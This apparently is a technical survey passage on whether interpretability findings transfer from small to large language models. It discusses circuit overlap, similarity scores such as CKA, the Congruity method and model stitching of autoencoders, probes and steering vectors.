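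The choice of prompts can determine whether a model does the task well enough for there to be a circuit to replicate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small almost always preferred the right name, but *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that it did so only 57% of the time and classified it as unable to do the task. Different prompts are the most likely explanation. Because GPT-2 small failed, the 2026 study looked for the familiar types of head in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Its main conclusion is that a head's attention pattern doesn't establish its causal role in the task.

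### Circuits above 12 billion parameters

Most circuit studies of much larger models don't compare sizes. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* studied Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads across 80 layers of 64. It calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the logit of the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in the activations of all 45 components from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that answer.

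The most important of these were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Earlier "content gatherer" heads bring them information from the text of that option. The researchers could compress what the correct letter heads use to choose a letter into three dimensions without reducing performance. With random letters in place of A to D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so these heads respond partly to features specific to the usual labels.

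This case study can't test transfer from a smaller model, because the smaller models in the family can't do the task. The 1 and 7 billion parameter versions scored 25% and 26% on picking the right letter from four options, compared with 68% for Chinchilla. Merullo and colleagues later found heads in the much smaller GPT-2 Medium that play a similar role in a task about the colours of objects. They borrowed the name "content gatherer" for these heads, but describe the resemblance as qualitative.

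The same difficulty arises at 405 billion parameters. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) tested whether models can track what each character in a story believes. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored between 88% and 97% on the test's two conditions, and the researchers chose them, along with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for mechanistic analysis. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 45% and 29%. Small models may lack many of the abilities that make large models interesting.

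*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) applies the same test to models from small ones up to 72 billion parameters to study how a model's own earlier "yes" or "no" affects its later answers. For each model, the researchers ranked the attention heads on one half of the data. On the other half, they copied the outputs of the top ten heads from a conversation with "yes" into one with "no". This reproduced the whole effect or slightly more in the smallest models, 41% to 79% of it at 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% at 70 to 72 billion. Copying ten random heads never reproduced more than 10%.

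The paper concludes that the circuit is spread across more heads in larger models. But ten heads are a much smaller fraction of a 70-billion-parameter model, so the trend is partly due to patching the same number of heads at every size. Patching the top 1% of heads as well would show whether the circuit takes up a larger share of the model's heads or only a larger number of them.

Other large models have more concentrated circuits. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, including Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters. A few heads carried most of the effect in a task about matching relations between objects. Setting three heads to zero reduced the 26-billion-parameter model's accuracy to chance when it answered directly, but it still answered every question correctly when it wrote out its reasoning first. A large model can therefore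 depend on a small circuit for one way of answering but not for another, so a comparison across sizes should either let all the models reason in text or let none of them do so.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits in two models means that the mechanisms differ, using a task that stayed the same throughout. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to continue with the target. In four conditions, the words came from a single frequency band in Pythia's training text. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the bands. With three separate draws of prompts for each condition and five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted 75 circuits.

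The search method, ACDC, removes an edge if corrupting it changes the output distribution by less than a threshold, and repeats this until no more edges can go. To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$, the researchers divided the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 56 have 144 distinct edges in total, so $J$ is 56/144, or 0.39. Two circuits from the same band in Pythia-1.4B overlap by about this much.

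| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions | Benefit of band-specific edges that carries over to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
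| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. This is some evidence that Pythia processes rare and common words with partly different circuits, but the results in the last column are evidence against this. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so they were hardly specific to that band.

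Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters. The strict common core did much worse in larger models, probably because larger models have more interchangeable routes and the search doesn't always pick the same one. In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. The output followed the copied stream at least 94% of the time in these models, as it did when both prompts came from the same band. A smaller repeat on subject-verb agreement also found different edges with similar performance.

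Overlap scores also need a baseline that accounts for circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of the edges have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.18 for Pythia-70M and 0.014 for Pythia-1.4B. The observed overlap falls by half between these two models, but its ratio to chance rises from about four to 27. A plot of raw overlap against model size would make the larger model's circuits look less consistent than they are.

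### Edge-level and source-level scores

The rule for scoring a circuit can completely hide these differences. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected connections, while the looser source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection from the circuit's components.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict common core at both the edge level and the source level. The source-level score was 22 percentage points higher in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. Source-level scoring can therefore make a small set of edges look equally sufficient in both models when only the smaller model's set is close to sufficient. Comparisons across sizes should report edge-level scores and treat source-level scores as an upper bound at most.

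They describe the comparison by Tigges and colleagues as source-level work, which seems only partly fair. Tigges and colleagues write that they corrupted the individual edges outside the circuit when they applied the 80% threshold, which is edge-level scoring. But their circuit comparisons count nodes, and their step-by-step test concerns whole heads, so neither would show whether two circuits connect the same heads differently.

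The search method also affects which circuit is found. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ACDC with the gradient-based method that Tigges and colleagues used, the two sets of circuits overlapped by only 0.28 to 0.60. In the larger models, the gradient-based circuits also kept very little of the model's accuracy when they had the same number of edges as the ACDC circuits. Researchers should therefore use the same search method on small and large models. These results don't invalidate the circuits that Tigges and colleagues found, because those could grow until they passed the threshold.

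### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A finding of no functional difference means little if the tests can't detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a test case that did contain two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised table.

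Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not memorised answers, and ablating the MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the tests detected the difference.

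This control involves an almost complete separation between attention and MLP layers in very small networks. Two mechanisms that share most of their parts would be harder to tell apart. In the main experiment, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage for a circuit's own band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models showed an advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers switched to zero or mean ablation, and they attribute it to the original ablation method. But zero ablation left models with 410 million or more parameters performing close to chance, so it could hardly have revealed an advantage in those models.

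The search also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so the circuits would look the same even if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. The result is best read as evidence against large functional differences between whole circuits. It does not rule out small differences or differences within a component.

### Non-unique explanations

Work on much smaller networks suggests that noisy searches are only part of the problem. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. A single network could contain several circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's internal states under intervention. The number of valid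 explanations grew steeply with network size.

If this holds for language models, a larger model contains more acceptable circuits for a search to find, so low overlap becomes more likely even when the mechanism hasn't changed. A match also becomes less informative, because finding an algorithm in both a small and a large model shows only that it is one valid description of each. Another algorithm might also fit both models, or only one of them.

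High overlap between two circuits doesn't show that they work the same way. Merullo and colleagues compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, one for identifying the indirect object and one for naming the colour of an object in a list. Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Yet a few heads outside the shared set reverse the logic of a whole step, because the indirect object circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from a name, while the colour circuit uses content gatherers to steer them towards the word to copy.

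The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and didn't help. When the researchers intervened on four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. So the same heads can be active in two tasks but help in only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a related result by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which a name mover head kept its role across differently worded prompts but carried different internal signals.

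### Repeated searches at each size

Edge overlap isn't defined for two models of different sizes, since their heads have no common labels. Researchers have to compare the roles of the heads instead, as Tigges and colleagues did, but a role can appear or disappear because of noise in the circuit search. Repeating the search on fresh prompts shows which parts of a circuit are stable enough to compare.

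A majority vote is a simple way to combine the results. If each search includes an unimportant edge 20% of the time and an important one 90% of the time, requiring an edge to appear in at least three of five independent searches would keep about 6% of the unimportant edges and 99% of the important ones. However, the vote can drop edges the model needs when several routes can substitute for one another. If a model has three equally good routes and each search picks one at random, most of their edges will fail the vote, even though the model needs one of the routes. The combined circuit therefore has to pass the faithfulness test again.

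In the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted, 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions also appeared in all three draws, compared with about 1% of the edges specific to one band. The common edges also connected familiar components. In every model above 70 million parameters, heads with the standard induction pattern and heads that attend to the previous token were much more likely than other heads to belong to the common core. The induction heads' weights were also better suited than those of other heads in the same layers to reading the output of earlier previous-token heads. These findings are more direct evidence than any overlap score could be that models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters share the same two-step copying circuit, because they concern both the circuit's parts and their connections.

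The two studies measured different kinds of stability, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Tigges and colleagues kept the prompts fixed, compared the nodes in each circuit across training checkpoints, and found that circuits changed less in larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues later kept the weights fixed, compared the edges across different draws of prompts, and found that circuits varied more in larger models. Larger models could well use a stable set of heads with many interchangeable connections between them.

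Repeated searches on the same model measure only the noise in the search. Comparing sizes also requires an estimate of how much a circuit would vary if the same model were trained again from another seed. For example, the absence of duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M could be an accident of one search, an accident of one training run or a regular feature of models that small. More searches on the same model would test the first possibility, and the extra Pythia seeds could help distinguish the other two.

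All this multiplies the compute needed. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. For models of 1 billion parameters or more, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five draws instead of three. For much larger models, it may be more practical to predict the circuit from a smaller model and use the compute to test that prediction.

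## Similarity of internal representations

Researchers can also compare two models without finding a circuit in either. They give both models the same inputs, record the activations and calculate how similar the two sets are. This takes little more compute than running the models, so it is practical even for models too large for circuit searches. But a similarity score measures only what information the activations contain and how they arrange it, while a mechanism also includes what later layers do with that information.

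### Comparing models of different widths

The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 5,120 in Pythia-12B, so researchers can't compare the two models' activations number by number. Instead, they compare how similar the activations for different inputs are within each model. If the small model has similar activations for two sentences about cooking and very different ones for a sentence about tax law, they can check whether the same is true of the large model.

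For $n$ inputs, the activations form a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d_X$ columns for one model, and a table $Y$ with $n$ rows and $d_Y$ columns for the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a standard score for comparing them. After subtracting each column's mean, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

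where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. CKA ignores rotations of either model's activations, which is useful because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. It also ignores overall scale.

An older score, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first keeps only the directions that account for most of the variance in each model. It then pairs directions from the two models so that they correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. SVCCA also ignores how strongly each model represents the directions it keeps. Suppose a small model represents two unrelated properties of a text equally strongly, and a large model represents the first three times as strongly as the second. SVCCA gives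 1 if it keeps both directions, while CKA gives 0.78.

### The same information, used differently

Neither score depends on what the rest of the model does with the activations. In this invented example, a two-dimensional model and a four-dimensional one both represent whether a text is in French or English and whether it is a question or a statement.

| Text | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
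| French question | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| French statement | (1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| English question | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| English statement | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1, −1) |

The numerator of CKA is 64 and the denominator is $4\sqrt2 \times 8\sqrt2$, also 64, so the score is a perfect 1. Suppose the small model's later layers output "yes" whenever the text is French, and the large model's output "yes" whenever the text is a question. The models' outputs agree on two of the four texts. Removing the language information would ruin the small model's outputs and leave the large model's unchanged, but the CKA score would not predict this difference.

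A low score is also hard to interpret. CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions, but a mechanism may depend on a direction with very little variance. Two models could share that mechanism and still have a low score because they differ in other directions.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. The hypothesis covers models with different designs and even different kinds of input. Their main evidence was that the representations of language models and vision models became more similar as the models became more capable.

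Trott notes that if the hypothesis is correct, larger and better language models might also converge on more similar mechanisms. This would help with generalising from one large model to another, but it would help less with generalising from a small model, since small models would have converged least.

### How width, depth and sample size inflate the scores

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is scored. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider and deeper models get higher similarity scores even when their activations are unrelated.

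Width matters because two sets of random numbers always correlate slightly, and wider models have more pairs of columns that can do so. If every activation is independent random noise with variance 1, the expected total of the squared covariances between the two models is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

For two unrelated models of the same width $d$, this makes CKA approximately $d/(n+d)$ instead of zero. The table gives this value for three Pythia widths.

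| Number of inputs | Width 512 (70M) | Width 2,048 (1B and 1.4B) | Width 5,120 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. But the trend is the same, and researchers using about a thousand inputs could easily mistake it for convergence.

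Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two six-layer models have 36 pairs of layers, and two 36-layer models have 1,296. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound on this effect that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so the bound is about 40% higher for the 36-layer models.

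Scores based on nearest neighbours are much less sensitive to width. Mutual $k$-nearest neighbours finds the $k$ inputs with the closest activations to each input in each model, then averages the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. For unrelated models and $n$ inputs, the expected share is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, which is about 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

### Calibration against shuffled data

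Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the inputs no longer match:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's activations, using the same order for all its layers, so that each input is paired with the wrong one.
3. Calculate the maximum again, and repeat with a few hundred different shuffles.
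4. Set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
5. Report $\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$, where $s$ is the original score.

If the original score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. The shuffled runs have to include the search over layers, because the score still rose with depth when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

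They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of language and vision models. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The representations of more capable models therefore seem to be more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry is more alike.

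In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. They point out that nearest-neighbour comparisons are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the effect of scope from the effect of distances, they built a global score that also ignores exact distances. It measures the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length.

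On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration. Its correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.97. This high correlation is partly expected, because the "global" score partly measures local structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

The evidence on distances is more convincing. You et al. reduced the credit for each shared link according to how much its length differed between the two models. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10% received almost no credit. Stricter penalties inevitably lowered the scores, but they also made the scores rise less with capability, for both neighbours and trees.

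Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested agreement with larger pools of possible neighbours, which make it harder for two models to pick the same one. Agreement between vision and language models on the single nearest neighbour fell by a factor of 50, which suggests that they had mostly agreed on broad categories. Agreement between models that take the same kind of input fell by no more than half, which is more encouraging for comparisons between language models.

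It's unclear how much of this applies when comparing a small language model with a large one. Gröger et al. and You et al. compared language models with image and video models, and they averaged or selected activations so that each input had one vector per layer. Averaging over tokens, as Gröger et al. did for the language models, removes most of the positional information that an induction circuit needs.

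A shuffled baseline is also easy to beat when two language models read the same text. Their activations will match better than shuffled ones simply because both encode the words of the prompt, so untrained models would be a useful baseline, as with Xun's probes. To find out whether a difference in size makes the models less similar, a researcher would also need to measure how similar models of the same size are when trained from different seeds.

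Matching nearest neighbours are weak evidence that a mechanism transfers between models. Attention heads and MLP layers read activations along particular directions, so two models could have the same nearest neighbours for every input while their heads read quite different information.

### Interpretive equivalence

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to use the similarity of two models' representations to infer whether the models run the same algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is.

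Since circuits and interpretations don't match one to one, comparing a single circuit from each model is not very informative. Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of implementations, where an implementation of an interpretation is any network that the interpretation correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so they sample some by altering parts of a model that don't matter for the task. If a head plays no part in identifying the indirect object, changing its output produces a slightly different network that should still have the same interpretation. The algorithm, which they call Congruity, compares such altered copies:

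1. Make two altered copies of model A and two of model B.
2. Check whether the first copy of A is at least as close to the other copy of A as it is to a copy of B. If so, add one point.
3. Do the same with A and B swapped.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, add up the points to get $s$, and calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

To measure the distance between two networks, researchers fit a linear map in each direction between their activations and use the worse fit. They use the maps only to measure this distance, whereas in stitching they run a model on the converted activations.

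If the copies of A and B are indistinguishable, each check succeeds about half the time, so $s/n$ and congruity are both about 1. If every copy is closest to copies of its own model, both checks always succeed, so $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0. If the first check succeeds in nine of ten rounds and the second in eight, $s/n$ is 1.7 and congruity is 0.3.

The formula has a flaw that could matter for models of different sizes. If the copies of A are all very similar, but those of B vary so much that they are closer to A than to one another, the first check always succeeds and the second always fails, which again gives a congruity of 1. A large model may have more unimportant heads to alter than a small one, so its copies could well vary more. Reporting the success rates of the two checks separately would reveal when this happens.

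Sun and Toneva also prove how representations and interpretations are related. In simplified form, one of their results is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' representations. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. Similar representations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if each interpretation's implementations are also close together. A second result shows that, apart from error terms, very different representations rule out close equivalence.

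Whether two models count as equivalent also depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all models with the same outputs are equivalent. In practice, researchers set the level by choosing which parts of a model to alter, so two studies that alter different parts may be testing equivalence at different levels.

### Calibration on six known algorithms

To test Congruity where they knew the right answer, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting.

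They turned each algorithm into a transformer and then trained 100 more networks to carry out the same steps, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers would hardly distinguish them.

Congruity was high when both sets of networks ran the same algorithm and low when they ran different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two. Sun and Toneva conclude that the score can measure degrees of similarity as well as detect exact matches.

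The low scores for different algorithms are more informative than the high scores for the same algorithm. When both sets of networks come from the same pool of 100, the networks in one set can't be systematically closer to each other than to those in the other set, so a score near 1 is almost guaranteed regardless of what the distance measures. A harder test would use Congruity to compare two separately built pools that run the same algorithm, such as one of small networks and one of large ones. Researchers face the same situation when they compare real models of different sizes.

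### Can a 160M model stand in for a 2.8B one?

Sun and Toneva then applied Congruity to the indirect object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They made ten altered copies of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the known circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped. They measured the distances on 200 sentences.

The average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, compared with 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. This fits Sun and Toneva's reading of the circuit studies they rely on, that GPT-2 has one circuit and Pythia a different one. They conclude that Pythia-2.8B is equivalent to Pythia-160M on this task, so interpreting the smaller model would have been enough.

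The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Besides their circuits, the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and layer design, any of which could make models resemble their own family more closely. This comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effects of those other differences, whereas in the test with 600 networks the algorithm was the main difference between groups.

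It's also unclear how high a score must be to indicate a shared algorithm. One average of 0.43 included scores from different sorting algorithms. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's next-token prediction with its labelling of parts of speech and got a score of 0.48. So scores around 0.5 can occur without a shared algorithm, and nobody has shown that a score of 0.73 requires one.

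The number of sentences raises the same concern as the number of inputs does for CKA. Every model compared has a residual stream at least 768 dimensions wide, so if each sentence contributes one vector, an unrestricted linear map could fit 200 sentences perfectly, even for unrelated models. But Sun and Toneva's definition doesn't allow the map to stretch the activations, and the low scores between families show that the distances were not all zero. Repeating the measurement with shuffled sentences would show how much of the similarity is due to chance.

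Ten copies of one network also cover very little of what the theory means by "all implementations", because they share every weight and differ only in the outputs of some unimportant heads. The extra Pythia seeds would provide networks that differ much more, at least up to 410 million parameters.

Two pairs of models don't fit the pattern. Pythia-160M was unusually similar to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads might explain this but leave the question open. Copy suppression, which helps performance in Pythia and GPT-2 Medium but hurts it in GPT-2 small, could explain the first pair but not the second. In the circuit studies, the models therefore don't divide as neatly by family as was assumed in the comparison.

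The method also saves less effort than the conclusion implies. Sun and Toneva had to know which heads mattered in each model, including the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so that they could alter only the unimportant ones. They got this information from earlier circuit studies. They reply that Congruity doesn't need a minimal circuit and that faster patching methods can find enough unimportant parts. That seems right, but researchers would still have to run those methods on the large model.

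Whether the small model can stand in for the large one also depends on what a researcher wants to know. Someone who studied only Pythia-160M would learn the main steps of the algorithm but miss the duplicate-token heads that Tigges and colleagues found in the larger models.

Pythia-70M never learned the indirect object task, so it could be used to check whether Congruity detects a shared algorithm or membership in the same model family. Researchers could alter randomly chosen heads in Pythia-70M and compare the altered copies with those of Pythia-2.8B. If Pythia-70M scored about as high as Pythia-160M does, the score would mostly reflect what all Pythia models have in common.

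## Learned maps from a smaller model to a larger one

Sun and Toneva used linear maps only to measure how far apart two models are. Researchers can also use such maps to convert something from a small model, such as a steering direction or a list of important heads, and test whether it still works in a large one. This is a stronger test than a similarity score, because the output depends on what the large model's later layers do with the converted activations. But researchers have to train the map, and a flexible enough map can create agreement between models that don't share the mechanism.

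### Stitching two residual streams

In model stitching, the first layers of one model process the text, a trained map converts the activations, and the last layers of another model finish the computation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of language models of different sizes. For a smaller model A and a larger model B, they trained an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector) in each direction:

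$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' residual streams at the same token. With MSE for mean squared error, the training loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A), h_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B), h_A) \\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)), h_A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)), h_B)\end{aligned}$$

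The terms with $\alpha$, which they set to 1, encourage the two maps to undo each other. The maps were trained on general web text, and the loss uses no task, labels or next-token predictions.

They picked a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score. The paired layers were 3 and 4 for Pythia, 6 and 10 for GPT-2, and 20 and 33 for Gemma 2. The results are close to a best case because this procedure selects for layers that are already linearly related. The table gives the next-token loss of each model alone and of the stitched combinations.

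| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models, limited mainly by the smaller one. That description fits GPT-2, where the stitched small-to-large model does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small, but it fits the other pairs less well. The stitched Gemma 2B-to-9B model has a loss 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so it typically gives the correct token only 40% as much probability as the 9B model does. It also does worse than the 2B model alone. Stitching together two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds would show how much of such an increase comes from stitching itself and how much from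 the difference in size.

Mapping an activation from A to B and straight back to A raised the loss by at most 0.02. This is weak evidence that the models are alike, because none of B's layers run in between. A map into a wider space can be almost perfectly reversible even if B's layers can't use the activations it produces.

### Sparse autoencoders and the rank limit

The two maps can also carry a whole sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. The transferred autoencoder maps the large model's activation down, breaks it into the small model's features, and maps the reconstruction back up. If $W_e$ and $W_d$ are the matrices that detect features and write them back, the new ones are

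$$W'_e = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W'_d = W_d P_\uparrow$$

with matching changes to the constant terms. Without further training, the share of variance that the autoencoder left unexplained rose from 0.21 in Gemma 2B to 0.42 in Gemma 9B. It rose from 0.11 to 0.39 in the GPT-2 pair and from 0.17 to 0.52 in the Pythia pair. The lower figure in each case is for the small model. An autoencoder trained on the large model would be the better reference, since larger models' activations may be harder to reconstruct.

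Part of the loss is unavoidable because Pythia-70M's stream has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's has 768. $P_\uparrow$ can write to at most 512 of those 768 dimensions, and $P_\downarrow$ can read from at most 512. If the larger model represents something only in the other 256, no linear map from the smaller model can capture it. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the map could reach at most a tenth of the dimensions. A successful transfer is therefore evidence about what the two models share, but it can't rule out an additional mechanism in the larger one.

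Chen and colleagues offer this limit as a partial explanation for the poor reconstructions, but judging by their own figures, it explains only a small part, at least in the two older pairs. Converting Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-70M's width and back passes them through the same bottleneck and raises the loss by only 0.15, while reconstructing them with the transferred autoencoder raises it by 2.16. The two increases are 0.04 and 0.96 for GPT-2, and 0.30 and 0.85 for Gemma. Most of the added loss seems to come from applying the small model's features to converted activations that differ from the ones they were trained on.

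The transferred autoencoder is still a useful starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from it took 30% to 50% less compute to reach high levels of explained variance than training from scratch. Fitting the maps took only about 1% of the compute of a full autoencoder training run.

Some individual features kept their function after transfer. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that makes a later attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. When transferred to GPT-2 Medium, the feature had the same effect on a head in that model. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a reconstruction score, because it involves an intervention and a connection between two components. But Chen and colleagues searched for a head that responded this way, and the same feature also had the opposite effect in GPT-2 Medium. Repeating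 the search with random directions would show how often such a match occurs by chance.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe and a steering vector need different conversions, even if they are the same direction in the small model, because a probe reads an activation and a steering vector changes one. The researcher maps the large model's activation down to the small model's space and applies the probe there. For steering, the researcher maps the vector up with $P_\uparrow$ and adds it to the large model's residual stream.

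Probes transferred well from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate on converted activations as one trained on the larger model. Probes built from a few autoencoder features also did better than chance, but they did poorly on programming and human languages unless Chen and colleagues retrained them.

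To test steering, they computed a vector for each of 20 European languages from the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They then gave the model 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language and counted the replies in the target language.

| Language | 2B vector in the 2B model | 9B vector in the 9B model | 2B vector mapped into the 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
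| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 9% | 62% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the mapped vectors worked 22% of the time and the 9B model's own vectors 32%. But in French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, the mapped vector worked more than half the time and the model's own vector less than 10% of the time. In the other 16 languages, the averages were 13% for mapped vectors and 37% for the model's own. Chen and colleagues score transfer by dividing the mapped vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and capping the result at 1, so French counts as a perfect transfer. The French result is better evidence that their method for making a French vector failed in the 9B model.

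Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text, and the maps were fitted on the same kind of text. The failure in Greek may therefore come from the map. Both models have a direction that produces Greek, but fitting a map mostly on English does little to connect the two directions. Refitting the map on multilingual text would test this.

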